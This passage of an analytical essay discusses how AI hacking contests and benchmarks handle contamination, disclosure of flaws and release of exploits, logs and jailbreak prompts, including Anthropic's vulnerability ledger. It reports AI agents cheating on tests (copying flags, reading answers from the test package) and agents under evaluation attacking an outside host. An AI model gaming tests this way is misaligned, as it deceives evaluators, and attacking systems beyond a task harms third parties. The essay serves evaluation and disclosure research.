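DARPA, the US military's research agency, used both invented and real flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

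Nobody outside the contest ran the altered copies, so DARPA could discuss the planted flaws as soon as the scoring was over. The 18 real flaws affected people who used the original programs, and the organisers reported them privately to the maintainers, who had already found and patched one. Any contest that uses real code has to separate planted flaws from real ones before publishing anything, because a record of everything the systems found could contain working zero-days.

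DARPA released four of the seven systems as open source when it announced the results, and said the other three would follow. Attackers can use the released systems too, and unlike access to Claude Mythos, they can't be withdrawn. But the systems relied heavily on language models that were already on sale, so the release gave attackers a way to use those models rather than a more powerful one. The systems also write and test patches, which helps defenders but is of little use to attackers.

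CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* (2026) announces a similar contest for students. Each team's system must find an input that crashes a real program, then write a patch that removes the flaw without changing what the program is supposed to do.

### When AI systems compete

Tests that reuse old capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are prone to contamination because AI developers collect training data from the internet, which has thousands of CTF write-ups. Live contests use new tasks, so a model can't have been trained on their solutions.

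In *Claude Does Cyber Competitions* (2025), Anthropic reported entering its Claude models in seven contests designed mainly for people. Two of these were about defending a network. The other five went as follows:

| Contest in 2025 | Tasks solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, for secondary school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | None | Not given |
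| DEF CON CTF qualifier | None | Not given |
| Airbnb, by invitation | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

These rankings are hard to interpret because they depend on who else entered. Claude finished in the top 3% at picoCTF, but 3,927 teams solved nothing, and among the rest it was in the top 5%. At PlaidCTF, Claude solved nothing, but neither did about 70% of the teams, so its score doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. Its Hack The Box ranking is partly the result of a researcher starting it 32 minutes late because he was moving house. Anthropic calculated that it would otherwise have come 22nd.

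The results are also out of date. OODA Loop reports that by spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of the expert-level CTF tasks in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compares live contests with old tasks as tests of AI agents. Its software lets several agents enter a contest through one team account. Each agent sees only its own progress, and the software sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each task, so the agents hardly disturb the ranking. The researchers tested three models, each with two sets of tools, in five contests in 2025 and on 180 tasks from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

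On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of the old ones. They may have memorised solutions to the old tasks, or the old tasks may have been easier. Lee and colleagues compared the events using a rating from CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, and found them broadly similar. They acknowledge that this is a rough measure and that they can't separate the two explanations. The models were also weak by 2026 standards, and each attempt had a budget of only about $3.

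A second experiment gives clearer evidence of how write-ups can affect test results. When the researchers let one set of tools search the web, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Across 180 tasks and three models, that is 130 solves instead of 68, a gain of 62. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and eight by following a write-up. If most of those attempts worked, cheating could account for the entire gain. One agent installed the test's software package and read the answer from it.

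Lee and colleagues also told agents without the search tool not to use anything they remembered about a task. The number of tasks solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers read this as a sign of contamination, but the instruction could also have discouraged the agents from using general security knowledge they needed. The difference is only 14 tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

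A better comparison would use tasks of the same age and difficulty, some with published write-ups and some without. Researchers would still have to account for players publishing more solutions to popular tasks, which may be easier. Live contests avoid the problem of published solutions, but each one happens only once. A company can't enter next year's model in this year's contest, so it can't easily tell whether a better result comes from a better model or from easier tasks.

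### Whether contests should keep solutions secret for longer

Contest organisers could keep old tasks useful for testing AI for longer by asking players to delay publishing their write-ups. The OpenStack maintainers who discussed leaks through language models assumed that new text takes about six months to reach public models. On that assumption, a task whose solutions are published when the contest ends stays free of contamination for about six months, and a one-year embargo extends this to about 18 months. Keeping the task free of contamination for three years would require an embargo of about two and a half years.

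A student who got stuck on a task in the first year of a three-year degree would then not see the solution until shortly before graduating. The long embargo would not help the players, who compete only during the contest, and they would find it hard to keep. If 500 teams of four stay silent for a year, there are 730,000 person-days on which somebody could publish a solution. At the invented rate of one leak per 10,000 person-days used earlier for distributors, there would be about 73 leaks.

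An embargo works better against agents that search the web, since they can't find a solution that nobody has published. But researchers can instead block sites that carry write-ups or read the agents' logs, neither of which affects students. It seems fairer for researchers who need secret tasks to write their own or pay authors for them than to keep the solutions from everyone who learns from contests.

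AI is already making the contests less useful to students. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, from a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, bans language models entirely because they are too good at the tasks. The organisers write that beginners lose interest in learning when others can get the answer from ChatGPT, and that authors lose interest in writing tasks. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) describes a milder approach, in which an "Old Fashioned" division has the same tasks as the regular one but a separate scoreboard.

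If students also had to wait years for write-ups, they would have even less reason to take part. Many task authors start out as players, so fewer students would eventually mean fewer new tasks. AI researchers would then have fewer live contests for testing their models.

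## What to release from tests of AI hacking ability

Live contests can't be repeated, so researchers compare AI models over time with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks they can rerun. Whoever builds a benchmark has to decide how much to publish. Other researchers can't repeat or properly criticise a test they can't see, but a benchmark made from real flaws may contain working attacks on software that people still use.

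### What a test produces

A test of hacking ability produces more than a score. Its designers write task descriptions and set up vulnerable environments, which are copies of flawed software ready to run. They may write reference exploits to show that the tasks can be solved. They also write prompts and the agent software that gives a language model tools and runs the commands it chooses. Each attempt leaves a log of what the model did, and the model may find flaws that nobody knew about.

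| Part | What a researcher can do with it | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Compare models and follow trends | Judge how urgently to prepare | Choose the most capable model |
| Task descriptions | See what the test measures | Learn which kinds of flaw AI can exploit | Learn which products and kinds of flaw to try |
| Vulnerable environments | Repeat the test on new models | Test protections and practise repairs | Practise unobserved, or train a model to attack |
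| Reference exploits | Confirm that tasks are solvable | Check whether a patch stops that attack | Attack anyone who hasn't patched |
| Prompts and agent software | Separate the model's contribution from the software's | Search their own products for flaws | Search other people's products for flaws |
| Run logs | Find cheating and grading mistakes | See how an attack develops and how to detect it | Copy the steps that worked |
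| Newly found flaws | Show that a model can find unknown flaws | Repair them | Attack every user until a patch exists |

Even scores can reveal something about flaws if researchers list the scores by product. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 13 Android apps. The researchers wrote 495 probes, which are automatic checks for whether an attack has broken one of an app's security rules. One probe for the home automation app Home Assistant checks whether another app has changed the phone's recorded location, because the system can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. The project found 23 previously unreported flaws, and maintainers had patched seven of them by the time of the paper.

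Zhang and colleagues published the probes and, for each app, how many of them the agents had triggered. For one app, they reported that agents broke 2 of the 20 rules about what a malicious app on the same phone may do. If those flaws are still unpatched, an attacker knows which app to search and has a short list of things to look for. This gives the attacker much less than an exploit would, and the counts help researchers compare apps, so the risk may be worth taking.

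It is hard to judge in advance whether run logs will be safe to release, because agents don't always attack the flaw they were given. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to turn each of 898 known flaws into an exploit that captured a secret flag. The two most successful models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, captured 436 flags between them, 159 by an unintended route, often a different flaw. Some of these other flaws were probably known, since the software was old, but others may still exist in the current versions.

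The logs may not be safe to publish even when every task uses a patched flaw, because they may reveal other flaws that are still unpatched. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, reports that agents asked to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered another, and that the work uncovered zero-days and incomplete patches.

Reference exploits can give defenders false confidence, because a patch that stops the published exploit may not stop others. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) found that another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 cases where the first had stopped working. Many of those cases may have been unfinished repairs, so the figure doesn't show how often finished patches fail. Even so, the result is a good reason for defenders to test patches against more than one exploit.

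### How much a release helps an attacker

The uplift from a release depends on what attackers already have, how much skill they would still need, and whether defenders can respond. Suppose N people would use the release to attack, and each picks one target at random. Let a be the share who already have something equivalent, s the share of the others who have the remaining skill, and e the share of targets that are still exposed. The release then adds about

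N × (1 − a) × s × e

successful attacks. Take 1,000 would-be attackers, half of whom already have an equivalent exploit, while 5% of the rest are skilled enough to use a new one. An exploit for a browser that 98% of users have updated adds 0.5 attacks. An exploit for infusion pumps, 90% of which are still vulnerable, adds 22.5. If every attacker already has an equivalent, the release adds none in either case. These figures are invented, and real attackers look for exposed targets instead of picking at random, but they show why the same kind of file can be almost harmless for one product and dangerous for another.

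*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a severity scale that Anthropic and its Glasswing partners are drafting, which also starts from what attackers already have. The scale rates methods of getting around a model's safeguards from 0 to 4, according to how much ability each method adds, how widely that ability applies, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover the method. A method scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expert help. Benchmark designers could apply the same criterion to each part they plan to release.

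How much a published log of a successful attempt would help attackers depends on which models they can use. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs the programs in web pages for Chrome and related browsers. Mythos Preview wrote exploits that could run code of the attacker's choice for 18 of them. It had three attempts at each flaw, at an average of about $204 per attempt. The total was about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. A log would therefore save an attacker with access to Mythos Preview roughly $1,400. It would give an attacker without access an exploit of a kind that none of the eight public models produced under the same conditions.

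Such an exploit still isn't a complete attack. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits worked on other versions of V8, avoided detection or let an intruder stay in the system. Many of the ExploitGym exploits need more work, because the main test switched off standard protections. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But they warn that a skilled attacker could finish an agent's partial exploit, so the log of a failed attempt may also help an attacker.

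AI companies can reduce the help their models give attackers by blocking requests for exploits. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on the ExploitGym tasks, so publishing those tasks gives little help to someone with an ordinary account. These filters don't apply to models that attackers can download and run themselves. On the private tasks that Heldt and colleagues used, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 out of 1 for attacks, close to Claude Opus 5's 0.600. Each score averages only nine or ten results, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, benchmark designers can't rely on company filters to make a release safe.

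### Whether the rules for software flaws carry over

AI researchers often borrow their disclosure rules from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned them not to assume that the rules fit. In their framework, the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and could use it, and whether defenders could find an effective remedy and spread it easily. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a vendor can write one patch and send it to everyone. Much AI research has no equivalent remedy. For example, no update can protect people from convincing fake text.

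A benchmark of patched flaws mostly passes this test. Wang and colleagues took their 898 flaws from public sources and included only those that already had a patch. Attackers could therefore read about the flaws before the benchmark existed, and defenders can install the patches. Having the flaws in one place saves an attacker some searching, but breaking into an unpatched machine usually takes only one good exploit.

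However, people can use a benchmark to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and its developers adjust it towards whatever scored well. Lee and Brumley note that developers increasingly use benchmarks this way, and designed their automatic scoring for both training and testing. Patching the 41 flaws doesn't undo what a model has learned from them, so patches answer only part of Shevlane and Dafoe's concern, although only organisations that can afford to train a capable model would gain much, and they could probably build similar environments themselves.

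Their warning applies more directly to an attack agent, meaning prompts and agent software designed to break into systems. An attacker can reuse it on new flaws, and no vendor's patch can make it useless. Defenders can run it on their own products, but someone then has to fix the flaws it finds, and maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the official description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions. The researchers withheld the prompt from the public version of the paper and offered it on request. The agent had 91 lines of code and a prompt of several hundred words, so a competent programmer could probably have written a substitute. Withholding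 the prompt slowed down less capable people, but it also made it harder for other researchers to learn how much of the 87% success rate depended on the prompt's wording.

Two years later, Lee and Brumley published their whole prompt. It describes the flaw and its patch, which were already public, gives general advice on working methods, and explains the scoring. Researchers can see from it exactly how much help the models had, and it is of little use to attackers.

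Experiments have given conflicting results about how much the agent software adds. A system that Riegler and colleagues built around a very small language model found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. They then removed the handmade components, which included a collection of exploits and rules for spotting suspicious code. The model alone could not crash the program through any of the nine flaws, though it identified the faulty line for two.

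In the V8 tests, the software's messages urging the model to continue or submit its work had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 built at least the basic components of an exploit for 13 flaws without the messages and 22 with them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to 8 with them. Mythos Preview reached 35 without the messages.

Handmade components may therefore matter most for weak models. If so, publishing them will help attackers less as models improve. But Riegler and colleagues also cite a comparison in which the same model solved between 20% and 80% of general computer tasks, depending on the agent software. Until researchers have tested more combinations of model and agent software, it seems sensible to judge each agent by what it adds to models that attackers can already use.

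### What benchmark designers decided

Some earlier benchmarks were simple to release. Cybench (2024) has 40 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, and BountyBench (2025) has 40 real flaws that companies had offered bug bounties for. The table compares these releases with five later decisions. A reference flaw is a vulnerable version of a program paired with a repaired one, so the scorer can identify which flaw an agent used.

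| Test | Released | Withheld | Main reason | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Tasks and agent software | None of the tasks | Designers judged release worthwhile despite possible misuse | Not needed |
| BountyBench | Tasks and agent software | None of the tasks | Same as Cybench | Not needed |
| *CyberGym* | Tasks, with crashing inputs and patches | None of the tasks | Flaws already had patches | Not needed |
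| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | Methods and results; the ethics statement gives no terms for the 898 tasks | Any new flaws and exploit techniques | To protect users until repair | When a patch exists or after 90 days |
| Lee and Brumley, ExploitBench | Code, environments, prompt, and logs from public models | Logs from Mythos Preview | Flaws already had patches; no reason given for withholding the logs | No date given |
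| Zhang and colleagues, MobileCybench | Test software, 13 app environments, 495 probes and five reference flaws | Agents' exploits, logs and the other reference flaws | They would give attackers working exploits | Reference flaws as fixes come out; no date for the rest |
| Heldt and colleagues | Anonymous results, analysis scripts and hashes | Target programs, exploits, patches and logs | Unfinished disclosure, and keeping the test valid | Researchers can request access; no date for public release |

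Andy Zhang led the work on Cybench, BountyBench and MobileCybench. In the MobileCybench paper, the latest of the three, he and his colleagues write that they followed the earlier projects' choice to release, but they withheld much more. This makes sense because nobody depends on Cybench's contest puzzles, while some of the Android apps in MobileCybench have over ten million downloads and many of the new flaws had no patch.

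The right time to release test logs isn't always when the flaws are patched. Lee and Brumley published logs from public models but not from Mythos Preview, although all 41 flaws had patches. The unpublished logs contain the exploits that no public model could write, so they could still help someone attack users who hadn't updated. They will help attackers less once comparable models are widely available, which Anthropic expected within a year. That would be a better time to release them.

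The ExploitGym rule has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues would withhold a new exploit technique until a patch exists or 90 days pass, the usual period for a software flaw. But a technique for getting past a protection may work with many flaws, and one vendor's patch may not stop it. If nobody can improve the protection within 90 days, the technique will be just as useful to attackers when the embargo ends.

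Agents may also use published scoring software to cheat. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation attacked an outside host, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. Lee and Brumley published their scorer but designed it so that knowing how it works helps little. It changes the secret values and memory layout between runs, and an exploit has to work every time. In the main test, agents submitted 429 programs containing fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit. Good design can therefore replace some secrecy, though it doesn't stop models from learning techniques from published solutions.

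### The case for open release

Riegler and colleagues give some of the best arguments for open release, although their main subject is restrictions on models. They argue that hacking ability is a property of the model, the agent software and the test method combined. If they had published only their score of nine flaws out of nine, readers might have credited a tiny model with an ability that came mostly from handmade components. Outsiders can discover such mistakes by removing one component at a time, but only if they have the components.

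Their tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, show why scores alone can mislead. An automated judge counted 40% of 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions in any of them. The same review lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 60.9% to 45.8%. The researcher did not record the individual decisions, so nobody can check them. However, the team released the responses and graded them again with three automated systems, all of which found GPT-4o more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4. Critics can also regrade the responses using different criteria, which they could not do with only the percentages.

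The small model also ran on consumer hardware, so restricting a leading model or withholding one team's agent would not stop others from building something similar. This weakens the case for staged release, in which researchers publish the less dangerous parts first and the rest later. A delay protects people only if defenders use the time, and no vendor is preparing a patch against a general method of attack.

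Open release also saves other researchers a lot of work. Wang and colleagues took most of their tasks on ordinary programs from *CyberGym*. For some of their Linux tasks, they reduced published exploits from Google's kernelCTF to simpler starting points. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes its V8 exploit results from Lee and Brumley's public leaderboard.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure it. They called for more public benchmarks and released the tasks and software for SCONE-bench, which tests the ability to attack smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain). The updated version uses 12 attacks that had already happened. Republishing these attacks gives thieves little new to use against the original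 contracts, but other contracts that copied the code may have the same flaws.

The argument for release is weakest for the agent software. If handmade components gave a tiny model nearly all its ability, publishing good components could do the same for an attacker. Supporters can reply that attackers already have such components, but they need to show this for the particular agent they want to release. Releasing scores, patched tasks and logs of failed jailbreaks is much easier to justify.

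### The case for controlled access

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, published the methods and results of its jailbreak benchmark but withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the withheld evidence. The benchmark measures resistance to jailbreaks across hazards such as violent crime and weapons, so it doesn't test how well a model can hack.

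Jailbreaks suit this arrangement well because anyone can copy a prompt, so misuse takes almost no skill. People can also download the eight models tested, and a developer can't repair every copy. Readers still learn that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, and that smaller models seemed to be the most affected. A hospital choosing a model can use those results without the prompts.

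Keeping the attacks secret gives limited protection, because Maple and colleagues chose known techniques from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and a determined attacker can find many of them. Publishing the set would mainly save attackers the effort of finding and testing the techniques, and the report already identifies the types of attack that worked best, including role-play. Secrecy probably helps most by stopping people who would copy a prompt but not read the research.

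Controlled access also depends on who decides which researchers to trust. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which develop AI models, helped write the report, and its writers consulted industry partners about what to publish. These people know the subject, but a critic may need access that the companies would prefer not to grant. Outside checks would be useful because the automated judges tended to label safe responses unsafe, and a problem with the evaluator removed one of the twelve attacks from the results.

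The case for controlled access to hacking tests is strongest when the tests contain unpatched flaws. Heldt and colleagues studied five private environments, some of which contained flaws that they had reported to vendors but nobody had patched. They identified the environments only by codes and withheld the types of weakness, but they did report that agents scored higher at repair in two environments and at attack in three. Releasing the environments would have disclosed zero-days, whereas a researcher with controlled access could repeat the experiment while the vendors finished their patches.

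### Keeping a test valid

Heldt and colleagues would have reason to withhold solutions even if every flaw had a patch, because publishing the solutions could contaminate the test. MLCommons similarly wants to stop developers from tuning their models to withstand known attacks. Designers should say which reason applies to each part they withhold. Otherwise, they could use an outdated safety concern to avoid scrutiny of their test, or unknowingly spoil it by releasing answers after a patch.

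Letting outsiders check the scoring can conflict with keeping the test new to later models. Each time Zhang and colleagues add a reference flaw after its repair, outsiders can check more of the scoring, but later models may have trained on that flaw. Their probes partly solve this problem because they check security rules instead of looking for one known flaw, so an agent can earn credit for a flaw that nobody had found when the designers wrote the probe. But the agents in the study could not see the probes, whereas a future model may have trained on the published set and could target the rules it checks.

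Designers have other ways to limit contamination. Cheng and colleagues used only attacks reported after the tested models' training data ended, which left them with 12. Wang and colleagues point out that most of their tasks have no complete public exploit, so models have fewer answers to memorise. But some of those tasks may be impossible, and failing an impossible task isn't evidence that a model lacks skill.

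A test can also be partly public. MLCommons's general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. Designers of hacking tests could split tasks based on patched flaws in the same way. Researchers would use the public tasks to examine the method, and the official score would come from the private ones. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination would be a likely explanation.

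Private tasks don't stay completely private when the model being tested runs on another company's computers. Heldt and colleagues used such models, so the companies running them received information about the tasks during the test, which FIRST would count as a disclosure. Researchers can ask the company not to keep the data or train on it, or they can run a downloadable model on their own machines. But they can't download models such as Mythos Preview, whose abilities they may most want to measure.

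## Checking claims when the details are withheld

Anyone who withholds the details of a flaw or a test asks the public to take some claims on trust. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, but wrote that they could describe only a few of the flaws because over 99% had no patch yet.

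### What a sceptic could check in April

Carlini and colleagues explained three patched flaws, which anybody could check by reading the patches, installing an old version and trying the attack. One in the OpenBSD operating system let an attacker crash a machine over the internet, a less serious one was in the video software FFmpeg, and one in the FreeBSD operating system gave an outsider complete control of some servers. The flaws were between 16 and 27 years old, so many people had missed them.

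The word "thousands" was much harder to check, because it came from an estimate. Professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If that held for the rest, Carlini and colleagues wrote, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more in the next category. The margin of error would be about four percentage points if the 198 reports were a random sample, but Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first, and nobody outside could tell how well those reports represented the rest.

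Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, as reliably as memory errors. Most of the flaws were memory errors, which a standard tool detects when the program crashes. No such tool exists for logic flaws.

Sceptics also had little information about failures. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It produced several dozen other findings, but Carlini and colleagues did not say how many were serious. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the system card, Anthropic's 244-page report on the model, had no count of zero-days, no list of CVE identifiers and no false-positive rate. The technical post filled some of these gaps but gave no false-positive rate for the findings as a whole.

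### How a hash commitment works

The technical post also contained 15 hashes covering about a dozen secret findings. These hash commitments, like those for exploit files in kernelCTF, let people check the secret documents against the hashes once they are released.

Suppose the finder of the Foldaway flaw wants to be able to prove in May that they knew about it in March. A toy hash could replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, add the numbers and keep the last two digits.

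1. On 2 March the finder writes a one-word document, "filename", naming the part of the archive that causes the problem.
2. The finder calculates 6 + 9 + 12 + 5 + 14 + 1 + 13 + 5 = 65 and publishes only the number 65.
3. On 27 May the finder publishes the document.
4. Readers repeat the sum and see that it matches.

The toy hash doesn't prevent cheating, because "kernel" also adds up to 65. Someone who published 65 in March could wait to see whether a flaw turned up in the kernel or in the handling of file names, then reveal whichever word fitted. A real hash prevents this because changing even a comma in the document gives a completely different result, and there are far too many possible results to search. Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3-224. A cheat would need about 2¹¹² attempts to prepare two documents with the same hash, which would take a billion computers, each making a billion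 attempts a second, roughly 160 million years.

Nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the document, but an attacker can still hash guesses and look for a match. The finder's document might contain only a project, a file and a kind of flaw, in a fixed format. With 680 possible projects, 1,000 files in each and 50 kinds of flaw, there would be 34 million combinations, which a laptop could test in about a minute. The finder can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the document before hashing it, because the attacker would then have to guess the string too. The finder later publishes the string with the document.

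Until the finder reveals the document, the hash shows almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Revealing the document shows only that somebody had it by the date others first saw the hash. The document might describe an imaginary flaw, a trivial one, or one that somebody else had already reported. The hash also doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

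A hash also doesn't reveal failed attempts. Someone could publish hashes of 1,000 guesses and later reveal only the ten that were right, so readers need to know what becomes of every hash. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal what each of their hashes stood for within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

### Anthropic's ledger

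On 22 May Anthropic extended the idea to a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each is a hash of a document that gives the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings, along with a separate hash of the proof of concept.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | Hash and commitment date |
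| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the identifier, project and kind of flaw, normally with the full document |
| Withdrawn before the reveal | Hash and commitment date, struck through |
| Withdrawn after the reveal | The revealed entry, marked with the date and, where Anthropic recorded it, the reason |

Anthropic doesn't mention random padding in its list of what each document contains. Most of the documents are probably still safe from guessing, because nobody could reproduce a long description word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it didn't have the information when it computed the hash, and a document with few details would be easier to guess. The finding's secret identifier gives some protection. If its eight characters are random, there are about a trillion possibilities, which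 would slow an attacker down but not stop a determined one.

Anthropic takes each commitment date in the ledger from its own records, and warns that the date may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it in the ledger. Suppose another researcher reports a flaw on 1 June, and in late August the ledger gains an entry for the same flaw with a commitment date of 20 May. The entry doesn't prove that Anthropic was first, because nobody outside the company could see the hash before late August. An outsider who wants to settle such disputes has to keep dated copies of the ledger.

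Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly delete a finding that turns out to be wrong. But it may withdraw an entry because it retracted the finding, learned that the flaw was already known, or merely edited the document, which produces a new hash and a new entry. If it withdraws the entry before revealing the document, outsiders can't tell why. Anthropic could solve this by publishing the reason for every withdrawal, since "edited" or "not a real flaw" wouldn't help an attacker.

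### The reviewers' figures

By November, the outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. They reproduce each flaw themselves, so their confirmation is much better evidence than the model's own assessment. But Anthropic hired the firms and supplied the findings, and the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws its models had flagged.

Outsiders can't recalculate the figure from the ledger, because Anthropic lists only findings it has reported or plans to report. Most of the 367 findings that the firms rejected are therefore probably missing from it. If Anthropic published a hash of every finding before sending it for review, and later marked each one's review result, readers could at least count the rejections.

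An average can also be a poor guide to a particular project. Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, a data-transfer program that people had already searched heavily for flaws, including with other AI tools. One finding was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives.

A flaw's severity rating can depend on who checks it. In Anthropic's November comparison of 1,868 cases, the firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88.0%. Agreement was lower for critical findings: Claude rated 302 as critical, and the firms agreed on 170, or 56%. If high and critical ratings both count as serious, the firms agreed that 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 serious findings were serious, or 96%. In May, they had confirmed that 62.4% of the findings they examined were serious. The rise from 62.4% to 96% doesn't show that the model improved, because the November comparison includes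 only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious flaws, so findings that the firms had downgraded were less likely to be in the ledger.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the severity ratings that were public in September and reported that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply their own projects' rules, which the model has no access to. Maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, though they may also prefer not to publicize a critical flaw in their own software.

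### What became of VulnCheck's complaints

Garrity had first examined the ledger in June. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger since the launch nearly three weeks earlier. The FreeBSD flaw, the only one with a CVE identifier in the April announcement, was missing from the ledger. Garrity also objected that Anthropic gave severity ratings without the CVSS metrics behind them, so nobody could see why Claude's ratings were too high.

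Anthropic has dealt with some of this. It updated the ledger in late August, October and November. The number of publicly visible fixed findings rose from 27 in June to 202 by September, and the FreeBSD flaw is now on the list. In November Anthropic also explained why some of its totals had fallen, instead of just replacing them. It still doesn't list CVSS metrics among the details it publishes.

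The ledger makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic revealed the 178 findings on time. Anthropic did not update it over the summer, so any findings it did reveal appeared weeks after the deadline. The deadline runs from the date of the report, but for findings still secret, Anthropic publishes only the date of discovery. A maintainer may also have received an extension. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, so Garrity's complaint was at least partly right.

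In a new review in September, Garrity noted that the site's main page listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Some of the gap may be patched flaws that Anthropic wasn't yet ready to reveal, but that wouldn't explain why one part of the site listed 70 CVE identifiers and another listed 82. Garrity also found 18 revealed flaws that were real but not new, because maintainers had patched them before Anthropic reported them.

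His argument was weaker when he compared the 245 withdrawn entries with the 202 fixed ones and questioned Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. Some withdrawals were probably edits, and the ledger includes many findings that no firm had reviewed. Still, Anthropic had given readers no way to tell edits from mistakes.

### Tests by an outside institute

None of this shows whether Mythos Preview is better than other models, which would require giving several models the same tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports such a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that publishes its results but not its tasks. The hardest task, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours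 to complete it.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes partial progress, such as a run that stops at step 31.

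AISI also described the limits of the result. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had given it access to the network and told it to attack. So the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but the test provides little evidence about how it would do against a well-defended one. More computing might have improved the score, since the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

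Anthropic didn't write these tasks and can't train its models on the solutions, which makes the result more credible than a score Anthropic calculated itself. But readers can't check the grading, and they need to know which version of the model the institute tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two versions, an early one and a much stronger one that Glasswing partners received in April. The institute first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first report therefore probably concerned the early version and understated the abilities of the model partners were using.

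### Reproducing the showcase findings

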